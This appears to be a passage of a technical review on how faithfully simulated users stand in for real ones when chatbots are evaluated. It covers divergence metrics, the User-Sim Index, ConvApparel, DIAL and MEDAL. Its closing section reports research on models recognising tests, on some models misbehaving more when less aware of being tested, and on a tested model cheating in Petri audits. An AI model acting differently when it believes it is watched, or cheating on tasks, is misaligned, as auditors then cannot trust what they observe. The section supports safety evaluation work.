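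The informed personas made conversation lengths more realistic with all three models. They also more than halved the emotion gap for GPT-5.2 but hardly changed it for GPT-4o-mini. The gaps in intent and feedback barely changed, and simulated users still gave far too much positive feedback.

Identity and word count became less realistic. Simulated users who were given a background talked about it much more than real people talk about theirs. GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 words per conversation with an informed persona and 659 with a generic one, compared with 150 for real users. The extra detail probably makes the chatbot's job easier, because it rarely has to ask for missing context.

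UserLM-8b was closest to real users in most respects, but it had two advantages. It was trained on data from WildChat, which also supplied part of the test set. And Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice to reject messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which prevented the long messages the other models wrote.

Overall figures can hide problems in a particular domain. Real job applicants mostly ask a chatbot to write or edit something, such as a résumé, while GPT-4o-mini's simulated users tended to ask how to do it themselves. Real applicants also often mention former clients or coworkers, which UserLM-8b rarely did.

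Some of the differences come from the short task summary. In one real dialogue, the user pasted in the case of a diabetic patient with fever, low blood pressure and a productive cough, and asked about the diagnosis and a blood gas test. The summary contained only the user's aim of analysing a patient's case and obtaining a diagnosis, and UserLM-8b generated a case about a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. A better user model couldn't have recovered the real case from that summary, although it could have generated a case with as much detail.

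### Finding behaviours without a fixed list

A comparison that uses fixed categories can find only the differences its designers thought of. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) derives the categories from the conversations instead. A language model describes how each user makes requests, responds to the chatbot, provides context and writes, and what each message does in the dialogue. The description leaves out the subject matter. Another model turns the description into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors from real and simulated users into 500 groups of similar behaviour. The paper then compares the shares of real and simulated users in each group.

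The researchers measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on direction:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log (P(c) / Q(c)).

With the real users as P, it is large when the simulator misses something that real users do. In the example with no complaints, it is infinite, because the formula divides 0.15 by 0. In the opposite direction, it is large when the simulator adds behaviour that real users rarely show, and in the example it is only log(1/0.85) ≈ 0.16. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each set with the average of the two, M:

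JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

For the example, it is 0.055 with natural logarithms.

Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real users for some of the simulators and for a second group of real users with similar goals.

| Compared with the real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
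| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |

On coding, even the best simulator was almost nine times as far from the real users as other real users were. Larger models weren't reliably better, and Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on both tasks. Many of the simulators also resembled one another, so switching to another prompted model may not supply the missing behaviours.

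Mixing two simulators can help if they make different errors. Choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random for each conversation made the gap between simulated and real conversations smaller than using either model alone. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, made the gap larger than using Gemma alone.

The clusters also show that Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated coding users were too polite, which is a more precise finding than "too cooperative". They asked for alternatives and rejected the chatbot's solutions about as often as real users did, but they were seldom terse or commanding, and they added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely wrote.

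To check the clusters, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. But they saw only the descriptions, so the check doesn't show whether the language model had described the conversations correctly. The ranking of simulators changed little with a different number of clusters or another clustering method, but the gaps became small when the researchers clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions. They attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary, which is plausible, but the size of the gaps still depends heavily on the descriptions.

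A later project, *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), adds a measure called coverage, the percentage of clusters of real users that contain at least one simulated user. It helps find behaviours the simulator never shows. But one simulated complaint among thousands of conversations is enough to cover a cluster, so coverage can't replace a comparison of frequencies.

### Whether simulated users react as people do

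Simulated users could match the 15% complaint rate of the old chatbot's real users and still be unrealistic if they complained at random. They would complain no more often about a much worse chatbot. To detect this, a tester has to change the chatbot's behaviour and see whether simulated users change theirs as people do.

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google designed a dataset for this purpose. They recorded 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. The chatbot had a good version and a bad one, but participants didn't know this. The good version gave helpful answers and searched the catalogue properly. The bad version was told to misread a keyword slightly, dwell on the least important requirement and add irrelevant fun facts, and it searched incomplete product information. It handled about a fifth of the shopping tasks.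 After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and marked how they had felt at each turn. The average rate of frustration was 0.06 with the good version and 0.16 with the bad one, and the average rate of satisfaction was 0.38 with the good version and 0.23 with the bad one.

The researchers then built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which allowed it to leave if annoyed. The second also received the three most similar real conversations at every turn. The third was further trained on real conversations. For the main test, the examples and the training data came only from people who had used the good chatbot, and the simulated users then talked to the bad one.

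Google's summary of the project (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) reports that the prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient. The other two simulators showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, although neither had been given examples of people using the bad chatbot. The table shows how far each simulator's behaviour was from that of real users of the bad chatbot, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 to 1, and for a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, it equals the total variation distance.

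| Behaviour | Prompt only | With real examples | Trained on real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Specific criticism | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

For comparison, two groups of 300 conversations between people and the good chatbot differed by at most 0.095 on any behaviour. The trained simulator was about that close to real users on criticism and acceptance, but its conversation length was still far from theirs. It was also worse than the prompted simulator on greetings and thanks.

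Small differences in this table may not be reliable. Meshi and colleagues also trained a simulator on conversations with both chatbots. On 8 of 11 measures, it matched users of the bad chatbot less well than the simulator trained without those users' conversations. More relevant training data shouldn't make the match worse, so the results probably vary a good deal from one training run to another.

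A language model also estimated the simulated users' frustration, since they have no feelings to report. On real conversations, its estimates correlated only weakly with the frustration participants reported (Kendall's τ = 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human readers did no better, at 0.12. People often don't put their frustration into words, so the test can show whether simulated users express it as often as people do, but not whether they stop trusting the chatbot at the same point. The participants may also have been unusually patient, because they were paid and knew they were using an experimental prototype.

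*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat to study a different reaction, pushback. Huang selected chatbot replies that clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said, then compared the user's real next message with a simulated one. The table shows how often users who responded pushed back by doubting or disputing the chatbot's reply or by insisting on their position.

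| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (smaller sample) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Luna's overall rate of pushback was closer to the real users' rate than Opus's was, but Luna didn't react to being challenged. Opus pushed back far too often, but it did so more after a challenge, as people do. Comparing overall rates would therefore favour Luna, even though Opus reacts more realistically to being challenged.

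Luna's behaviour depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that another model judged incorrect, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, objected that it was wrong.

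The size of the difference depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's replies claimed that the chatbot had misunderstood, often with "I meant". If all such replies from Luna and real users count as pushback, Luna reacts to a challenge about as strongly as people do. Huang estimates that between 30% and 50% of these replies should count, which leaves a smaller gap than the one in the table. The study also relied on language models to label every message.

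### Letting a classifier look for differences

Another approach is to train a classifier to separate real from simulated conversations and test it on new ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is ½ (1 + TV). In the example with no complaints, that is 57.5%, the same as for the well-informed annotator. High accuracy on a large enough test set therefore shows that the two sets differ a lot, even if nobody has decided what to count.

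Veyret and colleagues made this comparison using technical support chats from a telecommunications company. They trained small language models on 87,677 real conversations between customers and human advisors, then had each model generate new conversations by playing both roles. For the best model, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, a classifier correctly labeled whole conversations as real or generated 97.7% of the time. This implies a total variation distance of at least 0.95 between the real and generated conversations.

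People could barely tell Qwen's conversations from real ones. Sixteen volunteers compared pairs of conversations for realism and cast 333 votes, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, a system developed for ranking chess players. Real conversations scored 1,111 and Qwen's scored 1,103, which means real conversations would win about 51% of the time. If the votes were spread evenly over all pairings, only about 33 compared real conversations with Qwen's, so the volunteers might have missed a moderate difference. A difference as large as the one the classifier found would have been obvious even in so few votes.

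Spelling and tone explain little of the classifier's success. When the researchers translated everything into polite English, a simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was still right 96.1% of the time. But the classifiers also read the advisor's messages, which a model wrote too, so the results for whole conversations don't measure the simulated customer alone. When GPT-4o-mini played the advisor and Qwen the customer, accuracy rose to 100%.

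To test the simulated customer more fairly, the researchers had each model write single customer messages in real conversations. The classifier then identified Qwen's messages 77.9% of the time and those of an even smaller Gemma model 63.6% of the time. Yet volunteers found Gemma's complete conversations much less realistic than Qwen's. A model can write plausible single messages but become less convincing when it has to build on its own earlier ones.

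A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether a difference matters. If every simulated customer ended with the same harmless phrase, accuracy could reach 100% without any effect on the chatbot. Testers should therefore use a classifier to find out whether simulated and real conversations differ, and then labels or clusters to find out how. One obvious difference in *AutoSim* (2026) was message length. Simulated search users averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Asking for terse messages or providing real examples changed such statistics, but the classifier could still separate the two groups well.

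Conversely, two sets can match even if individual simulated users behave differently from the real people they represent. If simulated users swapped goals, the overall frequencies could stay the same while every user asked for the wrong thing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, therefore check each simulated user against the real person as well as comparing the sets. To test such checks, they introduced ten faults, such as a changed goal or an instruction to approve broken work. Four existing evaluation methods each detected between zero and six of them. Comparing the distribution of users' actions reliably detected the sets in which users approved broken work, but a changed goal is easier to detect in the individual conversation.

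### What the real conversations leave out

All these comparisons treat a set of real conversations as the standard, but the available sets aren't representative. WildChat came from a public chatbot page on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, so Mehri and colleagues suspect that developers are overrepresented. Short conversations are also often left out. Most WildChat conversations end within three messages, counting both sides, but realsim requires at least four from the user. The comparison therefore omits people who left after one bad answer, whom a chatbot's developer would particularly want to know about.

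The chatbots in the logs are also older than those in the simulations. In the 24-simulator study, the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model. If 15% of users complained about an old chatbot and the new one makes half as many mistakes, realistic simulated users should complain less, but the comparison would count this as a flaw in the simulator. Comparing real users with other real users doesn't correct for this, because both groups used the old chatbots. Huang avoided the problem by having real and simulated users answer the same chatbot message, but only for a single turn.

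Language models usually assign the labels, and their mistakes change the measured gap. Suppose a labeller detects 70% of complaints and wrongly marks 5% of the other conversations as complaints. If these rates are the same for real and simulated users, the measured gap is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 times the true gap, so a true gap of 15 percentage points appears as about 10. It shrinks further if the labeller misses a larger share of complaints from real users than from simulated ones. Liu and colleagues checked their labels by hand on 90 conversations and found them fairly accurate for common kinds of feedback. But the labelling model had marked explicit negative feedback only 15 times, too few to show how well it detects complaints.

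There are often few real conversations to compare with casual or emotional simulations like MEDAL's. The realsim collection contains only task-focused dialogues, 62 of them about mental health. With 62 conversations, an estimate that 15% of users complain has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 544 conversations, and people who agree to share such conversations may differ from those who don't. A person who just wants to talk about a bad day also has no clear task for a model to extract. Even reweighting MEDAL's moods to match real users would require logs of real casual or emotional conversations.

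## Whether a chatbot gets the same score from simulated and real users

The most direct way to test outcome validity is to replace the user model with people and keep the tasks, the chatbot and the rules for judging success the same. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the users must be the reason. Comparisons of behaviour, such as those in realsim and ConvApparel, can't test outcome validity because they don't show which differences in behaviour affect the score.

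### People in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues compared simulated and real users on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 tasks, and collected three human conversations per task. Participants read an instruction, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. A program then checked whether each conversation had left the company's database in the right state.

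The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the user, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The margin of error for 495 human conversations is about 4 points, so chance alone can't explain the 14-point gap, although the 77.8% is the highest of 31 results and is probably partly due to luck.

Four of the models were specially trained to imitate users or write like people, and the agent did worse with all of them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to realism. One of them, UserLM-8b, sometimes spoke as if it were the customer service agent. Naous and colleagues had considered the low scores on maths and programming tasks with UserLM-8b as the user more realistic than the scores with GPT-4o. On τ-bench, the scores with UserLM-8b were too low, so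 a simulated user that makes the test harder doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely each simulator resembled people, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they ask for and express clarity, and how they react to errors. Each of these is an average over several measures, such as the share of polite turns. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its similarity score is

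Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were in 15.3%, so GPT-4o scores 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 ≈ 48 for politeness. The formula depends on the ratio between the two values, so a small difference can lower the score a lot when the behaviour is rare. In a smaller trial, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their turns and GPT-5-mini never did, so GPT-5-mini scored 0 even though the difference was less than one percentage point.

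The fifth score compares the agent's success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. Sorting by difficulty reveals errors that an average would hide. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard. If the agent succeeds on 90% and 30% of them with simulated users, and on 80% and 40% with people, it averages 60% with both, but the calibration error is 0.10.

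For the last score, the researchers compared answers to a questionnaire about the agent. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between a model's answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is then

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 (1 − ECE) + 100 (1 − MAE)] / 6,

where D₁ to D₄ are the behaviour scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people. The last column of the table shows how closely separate groups of participants matched each other.

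| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task success, 100 (1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Questionnaire, 100 (1 − MAE) | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek's average is (45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0. Communication style and the questionnaire account for about two thirds of its distance from people. Task success contributes the least, with a gap of 3.8 points.

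The index is therefore a poor guide for a developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed. GPT-4o's index was 71.2, lower than DeepSeek's, and its communication style scored 31.5. But its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, task success and ratings separately.

### What makes simulated users easier

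Simulated users mostly wrote whole sentences and gave information early. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one task, where a customer wants to return an air purifier, the agent asked for identification and a participant typed just a name and postcode. After an authentication error, the participant tried again with a user name, and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o finished the task in three, and confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message.

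The simulated users also helped the agent get past its mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, a human participant answered "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and suggested another change to make in the meantime. It changed its approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode", in which users volunteer information, cooperate through errors and show no real frustration.

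This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one behaviour. The researchers tried a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, and it gave slightly less information at the start. But it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. As with some of Kantharuban and Mueller's personas, more lifelike behaviour didn't make the agent's score more accurate, though the sample is too small to rule out that a better prompt would.

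Zhou and colleagues could also check a model's ratings separately from its behaviour, because people had held the conversations and filled in the questionnaire. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three options, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

The program's scores didn't match people's judgments well either. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures. They judged 33% of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The two can differ without either being wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong booking. Some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring rules also contain mistakes. A simulator that reproduces the program's success rate may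 therefore still predict customer satisfaction poorly.

### Which people the simulator matches

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on τ-bench's shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the user model. The agent's success rate differed by almost 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user. They can't tell whether the newer model was more capable or had seen the tasks in its training data. Either way, two developers using different user models could test the same agent on the same tasks and report clearly different results.

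For participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. With simulated users, the agent scored too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score wouldn't correct the errors.

The errors also depended on who the real users were. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap widened with age. Simulated users were also worse at predicting the agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and they were poorer substitutes for these speakers and speakers of Indian English than for any other group. A developer who relies on simulated users could approve a chatbot without noticing that it serves some customers badly. Checking the simulator against an average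 of all participants could also hide this problem if most participants belong to groups that it predicts well.

### Customers who can decide not to buy

Participants in both studies had assigned tasks, so someone told to return an air purifier won't decide halfway through to keep it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, published in June 2026, instead uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for their child, and 793 of them paid.

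At three points in a conversation, the study gives a simulator everything said so far and a profile of the parent, and asks for the parent's next message. Another language model then rates the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for parents who eventually bought and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up the offer, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones, but the simulator produced almost no false purchases.

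Even a perfect simulator would show a difference between buyers and non-buyers, which the study presents as its main evidence that simulators can't walk away. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations, and then one writes "not now" and never buys, while the other asks about the price and pays. The simulator has only the shared history to go on, so it should write each message half the time. It will then seem too interested compared with the parent who left and too reluctant compared with the one who paid.

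However, the simulated parents were too interested whether they stood for buyers or non-buyers, so their errors didn't cancel out across all the parents, as a perfect simulator's would. When the prompt explicitly allowed them to be bored, impatient or dismissive, the average error fell to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. The study concludes that prompting doesn't solve the problem. But a well-calibrated simulator that can't know who will buy would produce the same pattern, so the prompt may have worked better than the study suggests.

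The original error would mislead anyone testing sales tactics, because it would make pressure look more effective than it is. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. But the study tests only the next message, so it doesn't show how many simulated customers would have paid by the end, or how far off the agent's simulated sales figures would be.

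### Simulators whose scores followed real ones

Ratings from simulated conversations match real users' ratings more closely when the simulator has detailed information about those users. In SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues compared the ratings nine chatbots received in simulated conversations with the ratings from real users, in 450 maths tutoring sessions and 459 document-writing sessions. GPT-4o played the users, with and without a user profile. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both sets of ratings put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

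| Task | Without a profile | With the best profile |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Document writing | 0.55 | 0.70 |

In tutoring, the simulator did best with a profile of how the student interacts, including message length, how often the student asks for clarification and how they give feedback. In document writing, it did best with a full profile of the user's background, preferences and style.

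These correlations are encouraging, but a simulator can get a positive correlation without telling most of the chatbots apart. In the writing task, people rated the chatbots about equally, except for two small Phi-3 models, which they rated lower. A simulator that always put those two last and ordered the other seven at random would average a correlation of about 0.53. In tutoring, each of the 27 data points is one chatbot at one level of difficulty. If people and simulators both give lower ratings on harder problems, the correlation rises even if the simulators can't tell the chatbots apart.

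GPT-4o also extracted the profiles from the same real conversations the simulator was meant to match. A student's profile lists which concepts they understood and which they struggled with, so some information from the original session carries over into the simulated one. A developer testing a new chatbot can reuse such profiles, as Dou and colleagues did to compare 18 chatbots. But the correlations come from the nine chatbots people had used, so they are only a guide for newer models.

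The other favourable result comes from mental-health support. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained simulated users for Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 real sessions, then trained a classifier to recognise simulated sessions and used it to find the messages that looked most and least real. For each of these messages, the simulator wrote eight alternatives, and the researchers trained it to prefer the most convincing. They repeated this three times, with a new classifier each time.

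The score was the share of the chatbot's messages that GPT-5 labeled as faulty. It was 3.02% in real sessions, between 3.07% and 3.31% with the trained simulators, and only between 0.98% and 2.54% with prompted models. The lowest of these scores is about a third of the rate in real sessions.

Agreeable users produce so few faults partly because of how the faults are defined. A false memory about the user counts only if the user objects to it, and a conversation that goes in circles counts only if the user shows frustration. A simulated user who never complains therefore makes the chatbot look better even if its replies are the same. Prompted models playing users also committed to healthy changes in about 40% of messages, compared with 15% for real people.

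The researchers also compared the fault rates of 14 versions of the chatbot in simulated and real sessions. The correlation was 0.53 before the training against a classifier and 0.82 after the second round. With only 14 chatbots, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. The true figure may well be lower than 0.82, because that was the best of several results and the third round reached 0.78. The simulator's prompt also included a summary of the real session it was reproducing, which made the task much easier. The 0.82 correlation is still the best evidence that simulated users can predict how often a chatbot will fail, at least for a company with thousands of real sessions to train on.

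### Ranking chatbots and estimating their scores

If every chatbot's score is too high by a similar amount, the ranking is still correct, but it becomes unreliable when unrealistic simulated users help one chatbot more than another. Suppose a shop is choosing between two chatbots, and 40% of its customers complain.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with polite customers | 95% | 90% |
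| Success with customers who complain | 40% | 80% |
| Success with the shop's real customers | 73% | 86% |
| Success with a simulator that never complains | 95% | 90% |

The simulator overestimates A's score by 22 points and B's by 4, so the shop would pick the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues tested only one agent with people, so their results can't show whether simulated users would rank several agents correctly. The SimulatorArena and DIAL studies are better suited to that question.

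In DIAL, the simulator with the most accurate overall fault rate didn't necessarily rank the chatbots best. Before its training against a classifier, the simulator trained on real sessions was close to the real fault rate, but its correlation across chatbots was 0.53. Llama without training on real sessions found too few faults but had a correlation of 0.63. With 14 chatbots, this difference could be chance, but it is a good reason to check the ranking and the overall fault rate separately.

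Some chatbot rankings stay the same when the user model changes. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots agree with users too readily, compared three chatbots with several user models. DeepSeek failed in 38% to 42% of conversations, GLM in 57% to 64% and Gemini in 67% to 72%, so the order was always the same. But the rates of the other kind of failure in the same test rose steeply with stronger user models. The effect of the user model therefore depends on what is being measured, and a developer has to check it for each score. Even a stable order could be wrong for real users if all the user models share the same bias.

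Developers often need to compare two similar versions of one chatbot, which is harder than telling good chatbots from bad ones. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues retrained three chatbots to make fewer mistakes, but the retraining had the opposite effect. They checked whether comparing the versions with simulated users would have revealed this. The table shows the share of faulty messages before and after retraining.

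| Chatbot | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
| C | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

The researchers report that the results with simulated and real users moved in the same direction for all three chatbots, but their figures for C moved in opposite directions. With real users, only the change for A was larger than chance could easily explain. The simulated users therefore correctly predicted that A would get worse, but the predictions for B and C remain unconfirmed. The simulated fault rates for the three original chatbots were in the right order and within a quarter of a percentage point of the real ones.

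Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. To detect the problem in the shop example, people would have to try both chatbots. Testing only A, the apparent winner, would show that its score was too high, but not that B was better.

### What MEDAL's scores can show

No real users took part in MEDAL's conversations, so nobody knows how well its scores would match those from real users. GPT-4.1 gave the top score of 5 to 70% of the German conversations and over 80% of those in every other language. It gave none the lowest score. The high scores may come from the simulated users' cooperation, and Mendonça and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may also be good at recovering from problems. Zhou and colleagues' results make cooperation the likelier reason, although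 MEDAL's conversations are casual chat, with no task that could fail.

The high scores also make it hard to tell chatbots apart. Some differences would probably remain with real users. Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones, and a real German speaker would notice when a Qwen model switches to Chinese. The order of the best chatbots is less certain to stay the same, because they differ mainly in a small share of flawed conversations. GPT-4.1 found false statements in 2.7% of even the strongest chatbot's conversations, and a user who asked more pointed questions could easily change that rate.

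Having people talk to all eight chatbots would help, but it wouldn't settle the ranking. If average scores from real and simulated users correlated at 0.8, the 95% confidence interval with eight chatbots would run from about 0.22 to 0.96. A tester would learn more by choosing two chatbots with similar scores and collecting enough human conversations to compare them reliably.

MEDAL also compared six dialogue evaluators with its human annotators. OpenAI's o3 agreed best with the annotators' overall scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.48, and GPT-4.1 did nearly as well. All six were good at recognising conversations without faults and about as good as people at detecting false facts. But even the best had F1 scores below 0.4 for detecting a lack of empathy or common sense, and the human annotators agreed with each other much better than that. An evaluator would score 0.4 for empathy if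 it found a third of the unempathetic conversations and half of the conversations it flagged were unempathetic.

The book editor's conversation shows how an evaluator can miss a problem. She asked for data on religious trends, and the chatbot asked her whether she had seen any. The evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the chatbot 5 out of 5 and wrote that it had addressed her questions effectively. The human score was 3.5 because the chatbot hadn't answered her. If she had written "That's not what I asked", the evaluator would have had a much clearer sign of the problem.

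Real users could make an evaluator's job easier, since some of them do complain. They could also make it harder. Mendonça and colleagues expect real users to be more varied and unpredictable than simulated ones, and an evaluator may take a blunt message as a sign that the chatbot did something wrong. The published F1 scores don't show which effect is stronger.

The scores also depend on how common each fault is, and the researchers deliberately chose conversations with many faults. Suppose 15% of the conversations in a benchmark lack empathy, and an evaluator with the error rates described above gets an F1 score of 0.4. If only 5% of real conversations lack empathy, the same error rates would give an F1 score of 0.27, and just 23% of the conversations it flags would actually lack empathy.

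The selection may also have made the evaluators look better than they are. Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to find the faulty conversations, so the benchmark contains too many of the faults GPT-4.1 can detect. To find out how an evaluator performs with real users, a developer needs a random sample of real conversations in which people have marked the faults.

### When the chatbot recognises a test

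Unnatural user turns could also affect a score by revealing to the chatbot that it is being tested. Anthropic counts implausible user behaviour among the avoidable clues in Petri, its tool in which one language model plays the user to audit another. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. When the researchers kept real users' messages and regenerated only the chatbot's next reply, the rate stayed close to the rate for real conversations. But the traditional tests were things like exam questions and coding tasks, and their format seems to have given them away, so the result doesn't show how much a simulated user's wording helps a model recognise a test.

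Models differ in how their behaviour changes when they are less aware of being tested. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that Claude models misbehaved more when they were less aware, while lower awareness in some other models went with less concerning behaviour. In another project, Anthropic gave Petri real system prompts, tools and code. Petri's audits then won 32.8% of comparisons for realism, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which the tested model cheated didn't change significantly. Better user messages alone may not be enough to hide a test. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a generator whose prompts were hard to distinguish from those in WildChat, but giving it to Petri didn't make the audits more realistic. To measure the effect of the user turns alone, a tester could give a chatbot the same conversation twice, once with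 the real user's last message and once with a simulated message that makes the same request, and compare its replies.
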